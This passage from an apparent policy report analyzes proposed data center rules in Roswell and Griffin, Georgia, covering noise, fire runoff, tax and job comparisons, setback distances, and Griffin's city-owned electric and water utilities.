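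The complaints don't establish that 40 decibels is too loud everywhere. They leave out neighbors who heard the same sound and didn't mind, and a hum that stands out on a quiet residential street might be inaudible beside a highway. The reading also depends on where officials take it, since a sound of 59 decibels at a house would be louder at the edge of the data center's property. A lower limit would need to specify where officials measure the sound, and preferably its pitch.

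Regional planners have treated noise as a secondary concern. Benoît (2026), in *Data Center Trends in Georgia and Considerations for Local Communities*, grouped it with appearance and the loss of other uses for the land, and listed energy and water demand among the major concerns. That ranking makes sense for the region as a whole, because most proposals are for large tracts, where a data center can stand far from the nearest house. But Roswell is a built-up suburb, and a data center there would probably be close to homes. Once the water figure is corrected, noise may well be the effect residents would notice most.

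Noise could also get worse if the city concentrates on reducing water use. Cooling systems that avoid evaporation usually move more air, which requires more or larger outdoor fans. Roswell could ask for both low water use and low noise, but a developer might then have to install bigger, slower fans, build sound walls or leave more space around the building.

### Fire and contaminated runoff

Data centers have to keep running when the grid fails, so batteries power them until diesel generators start, usually within a minute or so. Staff identified both as fire hazards, the batteries because many are lithium-ion and the generators because of the fuel stored for them.

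Lithium-ion battery fires are difficult to extinguish. When one cell overheats, it can set off its neighbors in a chain reaction known as thermal runaway, and the cells give off flammable and toxic gases. Firefighters may need to pour water on the batteries for hours to cool them, and a battery that seems to be out can reignite. Diesel is a more familiar risk, but a large data center may store many thousands of gallons of it. Operators also have to test the diesel generators regularly, which adds exhaust fumes and noise.

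The staff's most local concern was that water used to fight a fire could pick up fuel, metals and chemicals from the batteries and run into storm drains and creeks that lead to the Chattahoochee River. The river forms part of Roswell's southern boundary. Atlanta draws drinking water from it downstream, so a serious fire could affect far more people than the data center's neighbors.

Staff could justify planning for such fires without showing that they are common. Gas stations and warehouses in the city also store hazardous materials, and fire codes already cover fuel tanks and large battery installations. But those codes are mainly meant to stop fires from starting or spreading, and they may not ensure that a site can hold all the water firefighters use. A data center could reduce that risk by keeping its batteries in a separate fire-resistant room and building a basin or shutoff valve to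 catch runoff before it reaches a creek. Both are much easier to include in the original plans than to add later, so the city would do best to require them before it issues a building permit.

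## Jobs and tax revenue in Roswell's comparison

In the same April report, Roswell's staff compared a data center, a warehouse and an office as uses for an 80,000-square-foot building. Direct jobs are in the building, and indirect jobs are at suppliers and other businesses that depend on it. The last two rows of the table show the staff's tax figures divided by the staff's figures for direct jobs.

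| | Data center | Warehouse | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent direct jobs | 20 | 53 | 320 |
| Indirect jobs | 86 | 64 | 268 |
| City property tax | $395,920 | $15,837 | $35,633 |
| Total property tax | $2,491,120 | $99,645 | $224,201 |
| City tax per direct job | $19,796 | $299 | $111 |
| Total tax per direct job | $124,556 | $1,880 | $701 |

The data center would pay 25 times as much property tax as the warehouse and 11 times as much as the office. But the office would employ 16 times as many people as the data center, and the warehouse more than two and a half times as many. Tax per job is a poor measure of a project's worth, because a data center that cut its staff from 20 to 10 would double its tax per job without paying any more tax.

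Only about 16% of the total tax would go to the city. Most of the rest would go to Fulton County and its school system, so Roswell's council would be deciding on a project that mainly funds other governments. The split varies from place to place. Microsoft (2025) expects 25% of the property tax on its Georgia data centers to go to cities and 45% to public schools through 2027.

### Why a data center would pay so much

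Georgia taxes property on 40% of its market value. The staff's tax figures all match a city rate of $4.949 per $1,000 of that taxable value if the property is worth $100 per square foot as a warehouse ($8 million in total), $225 as an office ($18 million) and $2,500 as a data center ($200 million). These values are so round that they are probably rules of thumb, not appraisals of real buildings.

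Servers account for much of the difference. Georgia taxes business equipment as personal property, at the same rate as land and buildings. If the data center's structure were worth as much as the office, the other $182 million would be equipment. Equipment's actual share would be smaller, because power and cooling systems make a data center building expensive even without servers.

The warehouse's $100 per square foot, by contrast, is roughly what an empty warehouse might be worth. Machinery and some stored goods are also taxable, so a highly automated warehouse would pay more tax than staff estimated, and the 25-to-1 ratio is probably too high. The office comparison is more reliable because desks and laptops add little to an office's value.

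### What could reduce the revenue

Servers lose value quickly. Prince William County, a center of the industry in northern Virginia, warned in its *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022) that equipment yields less tax as it ages. If the $182 million of equipment in the Roswell example lost 80% of its value and the operator replaced none of it, the city's revenue would fall from $395,920 to about $108,000. That would still be three times what the office would pay.

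Operators replace servers, as the AJC noted in its reporting on the state's sales tax exemption, and the new ones raise the taxable value again. The city's revenue would therefore be uneven and depend on one company's purchasing schedule. In a colocation center, it would also depend on how much of the space tenants had filled with servers.

An abatement, a temporary property tax reduction that a local development authority grants to attract a project, could further reduce the city's revenue. Local agencies in Georgia have given Microsoft tens of millions of dollars in property tax breaks, according to the AJC's *Data Surge* (2026), though the company announced in January that it would stop seeking them. *Atlanta eyes new rules for data centers amid community concerns* (Proctor, 2026) reported that by August, Atlanta's leaders were considering ending tax incentives for data centers. If Roswell's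 data center received a 50% abatement, the city would collect $197,960 in the first year. If the equipment then lost 80% of its value while the abatement continued, the city would collect about $54,000, or one and a half times the tax on the office.

Roswell also doesn't control the valuation, which the county sets. The AJC's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia but are they delivering* (2026) reported that complaints about assessors undervaluing commercial property are particularly acute in Fulton County, although the assessor's office denies them. The data center would pay less tax than the office only if the assessors valued it at less than 9% of the staff's figure.

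The comparison seems to cover revenue but not the cost of city services. Including those costs would probably make the data center look better, because its 20 workers would put less traffic on the roads than an office's 320. Fire protection is the exception, because the data center's lithium-ion batteries might require training and equipment that an office doesn't. The fire department would have to pay for that even in years when the servers were old and brought in little tax.

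### How many people work in a data center

Staff assumed one worker for every 4,000 square feet of data center, which gives 20 workers in Roswell's building. That ratio is close to another example they collected, a data center with 35 workers in 134,000 square feet. OpenAI estimated about 30 workers in 200,000 square feet, which would mean only 12 in Roswell's building. OpenAI had no obvious reason to guess low, so the staff's estimate may be too high.

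The warehouse estimate also looks reasonable. Target promised at least 750 jobs at a 1.4 million-square-foot fulfillment center in Hampton, a small city south of Atlanta, according to the AJC's *Metro Atlanta cities question how many data centers are too many* (2026). At that density, an 80,000-square-foot warehouse would have 43 workers, compared with the staff's estimate of 53. The office estimate is based on 250 square feet per worker, which is normal for a fully occupied building. Many suburban offices have had trouble finding tenants since the pandemic, but an office that was only a third full would still have five times as many workers as the data center.

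Indirect jobs are harder to check. *Data Center Sales Tax Exemption Summary* (2023), from the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, cites an earlier state evaluation, which estimated that a data center employs 50 people and supports 217 other jobs. That is 4.3 other jobs per employee, the same ratio as in Roswell's estimate, so city staff may have taken it from that evaluation. If so, the ratio is poorly supported, because too few companies had claimed the exemption by 2022 for the researchers to use the tax records, as the State of Georgia acknowledged in the full version of its next study.

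A statewide ratio would also overstate the benefit to Roswell, since many of the 86 indirect jobs would be elsewhere in Georgia. If all 86 counted, the data center would support 106 jobs in total, compared with 117 for the warehouse and 588 for the office.

Industry estimates are higher. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said in Georgia Trend's *Data Center Dominance* that each data center job supports six elsewhere in the economy. At that rate, Roswell's data center would support 140 jobs, more than the warehouse but less than a quarter of the office's total. Albany CEO's *Impact of Data Centers in Georgia 'A Mixed Bag'* (2025) reports that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers credited Georgia's data centers with 30,070 direct jobs and 176,790 in total through 2023, or 4.9 further jobs for each direct one, fewer than Diorio's six.

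The 30,070 direct jobs can't all be inside data centers. Albany CEO gave two counts of the data centers operating in Georgia, 72 and 97, and even the higher count would mean an average of about 310 workers each. PricewaterhouseCoopers probably counted a wider industry that includes people in ordinary offices, so its total is little help in estimating how many people would work in a single building in Roswell.

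Higher pay at data centers offsets a little of the difference in job numbers. Prince William County found that data center workers earned more than $100,000 on average, so 20 of them would earn about $2 million a year in total. The warehouse's 53 workers would earn the same total if they averaged about $38,000, and the office's 320 workers would need to average only $6,250.

### Construction jobs and the 70% cut

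Building a data center takes many more people than running one, so totals that combine the two consist mostly of temporary jobs. Microsoft counts 2,000 construction jobs on its Georgia projects through 2027. A Columbus State University study, *Economic and Labor Market Impacts Analysis of a Proposed Data Center Development*, estimated that $3.9 billion of equipment for a project in the Columbus area would support about 16,139 jobs, but cautioned against treating them as permanent. Much of that spending would leave the region because companies elsewhere make the equipment. Roswell's staff counted permanent jobs separately.

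When WSB-TV covered Roswell's moratorium in January, it linked to another of its stories, headlined "Georgia job estimates from data centers cut by 70%." The researchers had changed how many of the jobs they attributed to a tax break, though the headline suggests they had found that data centers employ far fewer people than they had thought.

The estimates came from the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government, which studied the sales tax exemption for the state. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts published a summary, *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), in December and revised it in January. The revision cut both job estimates to 30% of their original values. The estimate for construction fell from 28,350 jobs to 8,505, and the estimate for running data centers fell from 5,471 to 1,641, WSB-TV reported.

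That matches the institute's estimate that about 70% of data center construction in Georgia would have happened without the exemption, which Bloomberg Government also reported in *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*. The revised totals therefore leave out jobs that would have existed anyway. WSB-TV's explanation that the exemption led to the lower forecast could give the impression that the tax break reduced the number of jobs in the state.

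The revision matters a lot to legislators deciding whether to keep the exemption, but Roswell has no reason to reduce its estimate of 20 workers, which is a count for one building rather than a measure of the tax policy's effect. The revision is relevant to promises about the wider economy, because the institute cut its estimate of tax revenue by 48%, to $227.2 million. A local official who still cites the original totals as benefits of the exemption is overstating those benefits.

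### Jobs or tax relief

Staff argued that Roswell, which is largely built out, should use its scarce land for employment. Roswell would need 16 of these data centers, totaling 1.28 million square feet, to match the direct jobs in one office. The comparison doesn't include sales tax on what office workers spend in nearby shops and restaurants.

Hampton's experience gives the argument some support. City leaders hoped the Target center would attract other companies, but data centers came instead, and City Manager Jeff Baker still wants a grocery store and more shops. Equinix, a data center company, paid more than $118 million for 262 acres of forest, or about $450,000 an acre, a price that many other employers would struggle to match. But grocers choose sites mainly by how many customers live nearby, so Equinix may not have kept a grocery store out of Hampton.

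The case for data centers is that the taxes they pay can lower residents' taxes without requiring much from the city in return. In January 2026, Mayor Fleeta Baggett of Covington, a small city east of Atlanta, said that a future Amazon data center gave it "a real opportunity to eliminate city property taxes for individual homeowners." The AJC reported that Covington's council and the state legislature would both have to approve the change. Homeowners would still owe county and school taxes, which are usually the larger part of the bill.

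Officials in Effingham County have made a similar argument for OpenAI's 3.2-gigawatt project. The company agreed to make payments in place of taxes, and one official said the payments could significantly cut county property tax bills (Jarrett, 2026, *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes*). Some residents doubted that the savings would outweigh the harm.

Roswell couldn't expect relief on that scale. At the power density of the Coweta County proposal, an 80,000-square-foot data center would draw about 17 MW, less than a hundredth of the power OpenAI's project would use. The $395,920 comes to about $11 a year for each of Roswell's roughly 37,000 households. The owner of a $500,000 house pays about $990 in city property tax before exemptions, so the city would need dozens of such data centers to do what Covington's mayor proposed. One data center could pay for a few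 firefighters, but that is unlikely to change many residents' minds about living near it.

If Roswell could choose between the office and the data center, the office would bring 300 more direct jobs but about $360,000 less in city tax a year, or about $1,200 less for each additional job. A council might well consider that a fair price, even though Georgia cities collect no income tax and many of the workers would live elsewhere. With county and school taxes included, the cost would be about $7,600 per job.

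The staff's argument is much weaker if the alternative is a warehouse. The city would give up about $380,000 a year for 33 more direct jobs, or $11,500 a year per job, and the warehouse's advantage in jobs nearly disappears once indirect jobs are counted. Breezy Straton, who leads the economic development partnership in Douglas County, west of Atlanta, told the Coastal Courier for *Data centers vs warehouses* that officials there pursued data centers over logistics after the 2008 housing crash because they wanted tax revenue without overburdening roads and schools. The newspaper cited estimates of 690 vehicle trips a day for a million-square-foot warehouse and 120 for a data center of similar size. Roswell's smaller data center would probably generate more trips per square foot than the one in that estimate, since 20 workers commuting by car would make 40 trips a day, but trucks serving a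 warehouse would still burden suburban streets more.

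## The data center rules Roswell drafted

Roswell's staff completed a draft ordinance on May 14, 2026, four months into the moratorium. The draft would make data centers a listed use in the UDC and set conditions for building them. The conditions are strict enough that a developer might struggle to find a site that meets them all.

### What would count as a data center

The draft's definition of a data center names artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency mining. If it left out mining, the owner of a crypto mine could argue that its machines earn currency by solving puzzles and don't store or manage anyone's data.

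Atlanta's definition is more general. In September 2024 the Atlanta City Council (2024) applied the term to any facility that uses computer or network equipment to store, process or send digital data. That probably covers mining, which is a way of processing data, but Roswell's wording is less open to dispute. Together with the narrower definition of data processing offices that Roswell's council approved in March, Roswell's definition would make it very hard for a developer to pass a data center off as something else.

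### Three sizes and a ceiling

The draft sorts data centers by floor area and allows each size class in certain zoning districts. The table below shows the estimated power draw of the largest building in each class, based on the ratio of about 6,700 square feet per megawatt (MW) in the staff's April report. The last column converts that power to a number of households, using the staff's figure of 746 households per megawatt.

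| Class | Floor area (square feet) | Power of the largest building | Equivalent households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Under 2,000 | 0.3 MW | 220 |
| Minor | 2,000 to 20,000 | 3 MW | 2,200 |
| Major | 20,000 to 100,000 | 15 MW | 11,100 |
| Unlisted, so prohibited | Over 100,000 | n/a | n/a |

The accessory class is for server rooms that support another use, such as a company's offices. A hospital or large employer could need more server space than the class allows. At 2,500 square feet, its server room would be classified as a minor data center and would have to meet rules that staff wrote with separate buildings in mind.

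Data centers larger than 100,000 square feet would remain off the UDC's list of uses and therefore be prohibited. A developer would find it much harder to call such a building an office once the code defined data centers. Even so, expressly prohibiting larger data centers would be safer than just leaving them off the list.

A developer who wanted 400,000 square feet might instead propose four buildings of 100,000 square feet each. The draft also requires a minimum distance between data centers, which would make this difficult if the city applied the rule to buildings on the same site.

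The ceiling limits a building's floor area but not its power use. At the power density of the Coweta County proposal, a building of 100,000 square feet would draw about 21 MW rather than 15, and one full of newer AI chips could draw much more. Savannah based its pause on a threshold of 10 MW, which avoids this problem but requires the city to check a developer's electrical plans. Roswell could limit both floor area and power.

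The largest building the draft allows would have only a third of the floor area that triggers the state's DRI review, so Roswell would normally have to get information about a data center's effects without the state's help. The draft therefore requires developers to submit water and energy plans.

### Cooling and noise

The draft prohibits evaporative cooling. Since staff overstated local water use by a factor of about twelve, the ban would save less water than they probably expected. A data center with average cooling whose computers draw 15 MW uses about 34,000 gallons a day on site, the same amount as 86 households by the staff's measure. The ban would still help on the hottest days.

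The rule on evaporative cooling is also easy to enforce, because city staff can see from the drawings whether the outdoor equipment evaporates water. But it makes the noise limit harder to meet, since other cooling systems usually need more fans.

That limit is 50 decibels at the property line, which is about a quarter as loud as the city otherwise allows during the day and half as loud as it allows at night. It is in the middle of the range at which staff had found complaints, but most neighbors would hear less than 50 decibels because they would live farther away.

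Developers would have to commission a noise study before construction and another afterward. The first is a prediction based on the equipment the developer intends to buy, and the second can show whether that prediction was right. But a colocation center may open with most of its space empty, and its fans will get louder as tenants install servers, so a building that complies in its first month could be too loud two years later. The city would get a better test by requiring the second study at or near full load.

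The draft rules would allow operators to test backup generators only between 9 AM and 7 PM. This would keep the tests from waking neighbors at night, though people at home during the day would still hear them. During a power failure, the generators would have to run even at night, and neighbors could hear them then.

### Fire and closure

The draft requires access for fire trucks. It also covers fire suppression, hazardous materials and site security, and requires coordination with the Roswell Fire Department and other agencies, according to the June 16 agenda summary, *Planning Commission Regular Meeting*. Coordination gives the fire department a chance to ask for a basin to catch contaminated runoff while the developer can still change the plans. A written requirement for a basin would be more reliable, because a developer could refuse a request the code didn't support.

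An owner who closed a data center would have 12 months to decommission it. Abandoned batteries and diesel tanks are dangerous, and a building designed around servers is hard to reuse. But an owner may close a data center because it has gone bankrupt, and would then have little to lose by missing the deadline. A bond posted before construction would give the city money to decommission the site itself.

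### How far from homes

The draft rules would require a minor data center to be at least 500 feet from residential property and a major one at least 750 feet. These distances would probably rule out more land in Roswell than any other standard in the draft.

A major data center on a square five-acre site would need about 78 acres free of residential property, counting the site itself and all land within 750 feet of it. That area would be nearly 2,000 feet across. The developer wouldn't have to own all of it, since offices, shops and roads could occupy the rest. For a minor data center on one acre, the total would be about 29 acres.

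The Data Center Coalition told the city that a distance of 100 to 200 feet between data centers and homes was reasonable. The coalition has an interest in shorter distances, but noise is one way to test its claim.

Suppose a one-story building covers 100,000 square feet in the middle of the five-acre site. That would leave about 75 feet between each wall and the property line. Suppose also that fans at the wall produce exactly 50 decibels at the line. The sound would fall by about 6 decibels each time the distance from the fans doubled. The table shows the resulting sound level at the nearest home.

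| Distance from property line to nearest home | Area free of homes, including the site | Sound at the home |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 10 acres | 43 decibels |
| 200 feet | 16 acres | 39 decibels |
| 500 feet | 44 acres | 32 decibels |
| 750 feet | 78 acres | 29 decibels |

At 200 feet, the sound would already be just below the quietest level in the complaints that staff collected. On these numbers, the coalition's upper figure is defensible if the data center obeys the 50-decibel limit, but the lower figure is less defensible.

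The calculation somewhat favors the data center. It treats the fans as a single point, although sound from a long row of them fades more slowly at first. It also ignores pitch, and a low hum can bother people at levels that look harmless on a meter. A longer distance protects residents if the equipment is louder than the developer predicted, and it puts more space between homes and a battery fire. These are good reasons to require more than 200 feet, but not reasons to choose 750 feet in particular, which requires keeping homes off nearly five times as much land.

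### One site on Old Roswell Road

The ten acres at Old Roswell Road where a developer wants to build townhomes show how the distances would work in a built-up suburb. The city's comprehensive plan designates them for industrial and flexible commercial space, which might seem suited to a data center.

The developer argues that townhomes would suit the site because it borders residential developments. If it does, the draft would prohibit both minor and major data centers there, whatever the zoning. The developer also says that stream buffers make the property unsuitable for its current mixed-use zoning. Roswell requires a 100-foot buffer along streams and a further 50 feet without paving or buildings, so a large building could not occupy part of the ten acres.

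New housing would also shrink the area open to data centers. If the ten acres were square and had no homes nearby, rezoning them for townhomes would bar major data centers from about 86 acres of surrounding land. The actual loss would be smaller because there are already homes nearby. But a landowner elsewhere in the city could lose the chance to build a data center because the council approved housing on someone else's property.

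### Rules in Atlanta, DeKalb County and Milton

Atlanta has restricted data centers mainly by location. Hansen (2026), in *Atlanta banned data centers in most of the city*, reported that the city council banned new ones within half a mile of stops on MARTA, the region's transit system, and of the Beltline, a loop of trails and parks around central Atlanta. The council added restrictions in the summer of 2025.

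Half a mile is 2,640 feet, three and a half times Roswell's longest distance, and a half-mile circle around one station covers about 500 acres. Roswell's distances are meant to protect people who already live nearby, while Atlanta wants land near transit for uses that bring people there. Even a quiet data center with no neighbors would be a poor use of that land. A developer in Atlanta could comply with the transit rule and still build close to homes.

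This may help explain why Atlanta was still working on the problem two years later. Proctor reported that in August 2026 its leaders were considering strict new regulations after residents across the city complained about environmental effects. Roswell's draft would, from the start, regulate both where data centers go and how they operate.

The bans haven't ended interest in building in central Atlanta either. Digital Realty, a data center company, has been pursuing a project near a MARTA stop. According to Hansen, the company says data centers inside the city serve a purpose that others can't. Companies that need servers close to their customers might see the same advantage in Roswell, and their buildings can be small enough to meet Roswell's limit.

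DeKalb County, east of Atlanta, considered the same two distances as Roswell. Its latest draft raised the minimum distance between homes and a data center from 500 to 750 feet. According to Williams (2026), in *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers*, county commissioners voted on June 23 to postpone the decision until August 11, then unanimously rejected the draft later that day. It was unclear why they changed course.

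One speaker at the DeKalb meeting, Keyanna Jones Moore, an environmental policy consultant and the Democratic nominee for a commission seat, opposed data centers. For residents who don't want any data centers, even strict rules are a concession, because they give developers a way to get approval. Roswell's council could face a stronger version of this objection, since the city's code already prohibits data centers and the draft would allow some.

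Milton, Roswell's neighbor to the north, was at a much earlier stage. WSB-TV's *Metro area city council votes unanimously to enact 30-day data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Milton's council approved the pause in June. Roswell's staff had finished their draft a month earlier. Milton's staff could have started from Roswell's text, but Milton is more rural and has large residential lots. The same 750-foot distance could have a very different effect there, depending on whether the city measured from a house or from the edge of the lot.

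### Regulation or near-exclusion

Roswell covers about 42 square miles, so 78 acres is only about 0.3% of the city. But the land has to be in one piece, in a district open to major data centers, and far enough from any other data center. Its owner also has to be willing to sell or build. Staff could use the city's maps to count the properties that meet the first three conditions, and the council would need that number to know what it was voting on.

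The ceiling would exclude much of the industry even if many sites qualified. Under it, the largest data center in Roswell would draw less than a third of the 50 MW that Johnson and Benoit call small. Most companies behind the recent wave of proposals in Georgia want campuses many times that size, so they would have little reason to apply.

That leaves edge data centers, smaller colocation buildings and companies' own server rooms. Companies could realistically put accessory server rooms in much of the city's office space. A minor data center might be possible in a few business districts. The draft looks closer to a ban on major data centers, because a developer would have to find one of the rare large sites away from homes and meet expensive limits on cooling and noise.

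A council convinced by the staff's jobs argument could reasonably want almost no data centers. By the staff's ratios, a 100,000-square-foot data center would have only 25 permanent workers. It would pay the city about $495,000 a year in property tax, which is more than an office would pay but not enough to change the city's finances.

If that is the aim, however, leaving the code unchanged might achieve it more safely. Once the UDC lists data centers as a use, a landowner can challenge one condition and leave the rest in place. If a court struck down the 750-foot distance as arbitrary, major data centers would still be a listed use, and a developer could build closer to homes than the council intended. The city could reduce this risk by recording why it chose each distance and by stating that major data centers are no longer permitted if a court voids the distance rule.

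Against that risk, the draft sets numeric requirements that applicants can see in advance, which would give staff firmer grounds for refusing a noisy or badly placed project.

### The Planning Commission's hearings

The Planning Commission first discussed data centers on May 19, five days after the date on the draft. The commissioners took no vote at the informational session, according to *Planning Commission Meeting*, a summary of the minutes. They also postponed the Old Roswell Road rezoning that night because one member's recusal left too few people to vote.

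On June 4 the commission postponed both matters to June 16. The agenda for that meeting included the townhomes, the data center amendment and an update of the city's comprehensive plan. The three are connected because the plan guides where housing and employers go, and under the draft the location of housing would determine where data centers could go. If the new plan, which extends to 2045, moved more housing into employment areas, it could close those areas to data centers without any change to the data center rules.

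The commission's decision on June 16 is unclear. Six days later the council extended the moratorium to allow further work on the ordinance, which suggests the draft was not ready for a final vote. The *Mayor and Council* agenda for that night also described a complaint from the homeowners' association of a senior community, whose members were worried about sound, lighting, privacy and security from a different development next door. A data center would raise all of those concerns, so councilmembers had reason to expect shortening the distances would be unpopular.

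The commission had to approve the data center rules by about August 11 for the council to adopt them on September 14, six days before the moratorium was due to end. The August date assumes the rules would move from the commission to the council's final vote as quickly as the March definition had. The commission's regular meetings usually fall on the third Tuesday of the month, so July 21 was likely its last regular chance to approve them.

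As of early December 2026, no council vote to adopt or reject the draft has been confirmed, nor has any change to its standards. During the fall, other local governments in Georgia moved toward either banning data centers or allowing them. The headline of the AJC's *Atlanta suburb considers, then bans data centers* (2026), from October 6, doesn't name the suburb, so it isn't evidence that Roswell chose a ban. In November, 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026) described a proposal closer to Roswell's draft. That city's mayor said its restrictions would help keep data centers away from schools, churches and residential areas. Adding schools and churches to Roswell's distance rule would leave even fewer places to build.

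## Griffin's moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining

Griffin passed its moratorium on January 13, 2026, the day after Roswell's vote. The city's governing body is officially the Board of Commissioners of the City of Griffin, the name used in its ordinances (City of Griffin, 2026), though news reports attribute the moratorium to the city council. Mayor Doug Hollberg is one of the board's seven members. Spalding County has a separate board of commissioners, which was approving a data center campus at about the same time.

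The city commission voted 7 to 0 for a 180-day pause, until about July 12. The city would not accept applications or issue permits during the pause for "technological facilities," a category that included data centers and cryptocurrency mining (WSB-TV, 2026). Planning staff were to review the city's codes, look at what other places in metro Atlanta had done, and recommend changes to the UDC. They planned to address power and water use, noise, and traffic. Data centers have few workers, but building a large one can bring heavy trucks for a year or more.

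### A use the code left out

Griffin's UDC did not specifically allow technological facilities, either by right or with a special use permit. A developer therefore had no clear way to apply for approval, and the city had no written standards for judging an application.

In the resolution, the commissioners also acknowledged that these facilities are a legitimate land use and that the city cannot prohibit them altogether, although they "can be reasonably regulated." This concession was risky because Griffin's code did not provide for them anywhere. If the moratorium expired without new rules, a developer could argue that the code amounted to the total ban that the commissioners had said was impermissible. Griffin therefore had a stronger reason to finish its rules on time than Roswell, which could more comfortably fall back on its old code, which expressly prohibits unlisted uses.

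The city set out to study a special use system, which would let the commission treat a small data center near a factory differently from a large one near homes. Griffin's planned industrial district would be an obvious place to apply it first. According to Zoneomics' copy of the code, new districts of this kind must be as close as possible to existing industry, and a city committee reviews the development plans.

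### Two possible projects

It is unclear whether any developer was waiting to build in Griffin. *Georgia Moratoria* lists no confirmed project there, but GatherGov's *Griffin, GA Development News* (2026), an AI-generated summary of public meetings and documents, lists two data centers as on hold because of the moratorium. One was on High Falls Road, with an estimated demand of 200 MW. The other, at Green Valley, had no stated size and had raised concerns about flight paths.

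Both sources could be right. A company can ask whether the city could supply 200 MW without applying to build anything, and either site could be outside the city limits. The summary is weak evidence on its own, because software can misreport a passing discussion as a project. But if it is accurate, Griffin had a more specific reason to act than Roswell did. An inquiry alone would not have given either company a vested right to build.

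### Why the pause included cryptocurrency mining

A cryptocurrency mine earns coins by solving puzzles rather than by serving customers, but to neighbors and utilities it can seem much like any other data center. It uses a lot of power at all hours, needs constant cooling, and employs few people.

Some local officials consider mining a kind of data center, including one named Akins in Bulloch County, northwest of Savannah, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Bulloch Commissioners Voice Opposition to Data Centers, Vote to Extend Moratorium*. The county's zoning code already covered mining but not data centers. Ellijay, a small city in north Georgia, adopted rules for cryptocurrency and data mining in 2024, which Zoneomics reproduces. A 2026 draft ordinance from Toombs County would regulate mining and data centers together because of noise, electronic waste and other nuisances. Electronic waste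 is a particular problem with mining because many of the machines can do only one job and are worth little once faster models make them unprofitable.

Griffin's moratorium covered both data centers and cryptocurrency mining, which also prevented a developer from avoiding it by calling a data center a cryptocurrency mine. A mining site can also become a data center after it is built, and several mining companies have converted sites to AI computing.

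Permanent rules need to account for the differences between cryptocurrency mines and other data centers. A miner mostly loses income during an outage, so it can often do without backup batteries and diesel generators, or shut down when the grid is short of power. Rules on generator testing and fuel storage would therefore matter less for a mine. Noise could matter more, because some miners put their machines in shipping containers or simple metal buildings with powerful fans. Many mines use air cooling and need little water.

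A cryptocurrency mine can also be a less dependable customer than a data center. Its income rises and falls with coin prices, and its owner can move the machines more easily than a company can abandon an expensive data center. This matters more in Griffin than in most cities because Griffin would probably sell the mine its electricity.

### A city that sells electricity and water

Griffin has run its own electric utility, Griffin Power, since 1895. The utility's revenues offset property taxes and help pay for other services, according to the City of Griffin's *Electric*. The city also provides water, sewer service and fiber internet, all of which a data center might buy.

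The City of Griffin has shares in coal, gas and nuclear plants through the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia (MEAG) and gets hydropower through a federal agency. Its utility, Griffin Power, buys nothing from Georgia Power. MEAG Power's *Corporate Brochure* (2024) describes the authority as a nonprofit that generates and transmits electricity for 49 communities, which own their local distribution systems.

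This arrangement could make a data center worth much more to Griffin than to Roswell. By Roswell's ratio of power to floor area, the 80,000-square-foot building in its comparison would draw about 12 MW, or about 105 million kWh a year at full power. A profit of less than 0.4 cents per kWh on those sales would equal the $395,920 that Roswell's staff expected in city property tax, and Griffin would collect property tax as well.

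Marietta, northwest of Atlanta, also has a city electric utility. Chuck Clay, an attorney for the developer of an 18 MW data center there, told 95.5 WSB that the project helps the city by letting it sell power at the highest rate it can. Clay's client benefits from that argument, and large customers can often negotiate low rates. Still, a city with its own utility, like Griffin, can make money from the electricity a data center uses as well as the taxes it pays.

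The risks are also larger. Griffin has about 23,500 people, and its average household uses about 1,000 kWh a month. The High Falls Road data center would use as much power as about 146,000 such households if it ran constantly at its requested 200 MW, and as much as 73,000 at half that. MEAG's 49 communities together have about 319,000 customer accounts.

Marietta's mayor, Steve Tumlin, says his city's utility cannot support a project above 20 MW. Griffin could presumably serve 200 MW only with new transmission equipment and a large additional supply of power. Its local lines run mainly at 12 kilovolts, and a line at that voltage typically carries around 10 MW. If the city committed to more power and the data center never opened, it would have to spread the loss over far fewer customers than Georgia Power has. Griffin also adjusts bills when the cost of generating power changes, so residents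 could end up paying for an expensive source unless the city charged the data center separately.

Griffin Power's terms offer some protection. For customers above 900 kilowatts who need nonstandard connections, the City of Griffin recovers its connection costs through their rates within five years and requires a contract of at least eight years. It can also ask for payment in advance. These terms should cover the cost of a new local line, but an eight-year contract is much shorter than the life of a power plant.

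According to GatherGov, Griffin has increasingly tied large infrastructure projects to upfront payments and "take-or-pay" contracts, in which a customer pays for an agreed amount of power or water even if it uses less. Such contracts would be especially useful with a cryptocurrency miner, whose demand could vanish if coin prices fell. But a contract would be worth little if the miner went bankrupt, so a cash deposit would be safer.

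Georgia law limits Griffin's control over large electricity users by generally giving new commercial and industrial customers of 900 kilowatts or more a one-time choice of supplier. A data center developer that disliked Griffin Power's terms could approach Georgia Power or an electric cooperative. The city would still control zoning, but its commissioners would have to decide whether to approve a data center that paid the city nothing for power. If the city were the supplier, its officials would have a conflict of interest, because they are supposed to protect neighbors from the project but would be counting on revenue from it.

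Griffin also has influence through its water supply. The city introduced new fees for developments that need water capacity, and GatherGov lists a charge of about $15 million, or $6 per gallon of daily capacity, for an industrial user in neighboring Butts County that wants 2.5 million gallons a day. At that rate, a 200 MW data center with average cooling would pay about $2.7 million for the roughly 456,000 gallons it would use each day. A data center that size would probably cost billions of dollars, so the fee would help pay for the water system without deterring the developer.

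Sewer capacity could be a tighter constraint. Cooling towers regularly flush out water in which minerals have built up, and some of it usually goes to a sewer. The city has committed $20 million in bond money to sewer repairs after repeated overflows. It is also planning a wastewater plant expansion that engineers originally priced at $98 million and have since cut by about a third, according to Govly's meeting summary, *City of Griffin Board of Commissioners' Workshop March 24, 2026* (2026). A data center that avoided evaporative cooling would put less strain on the water and sewer systems.

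### Spalding, Pike and Lamar counties

Griffin's moratorium applied only inside the city. On February 2, less than three weeks after the city's vote, Spalding County's commissioners voted 4 to 0 to rezone land on Jackson Road for a data center campus. Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), an AI-generated meeting summary, reports that the rezoning ordinance included conditions agreed on earlier.

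County commissioners had already given initial approval in July, probably of 2025, to rules requiring closed-loop cooling, noise studies and plans for dismantling a closed data center, according to Citizen Portal's *Board OKs first reading of data‑center zoning changes*. Developers would also have to submit statements that water, sewer, gas and electric service was available. If Griffin was the supplier, this requirement would give the city a say in a project outside its zoning authority.

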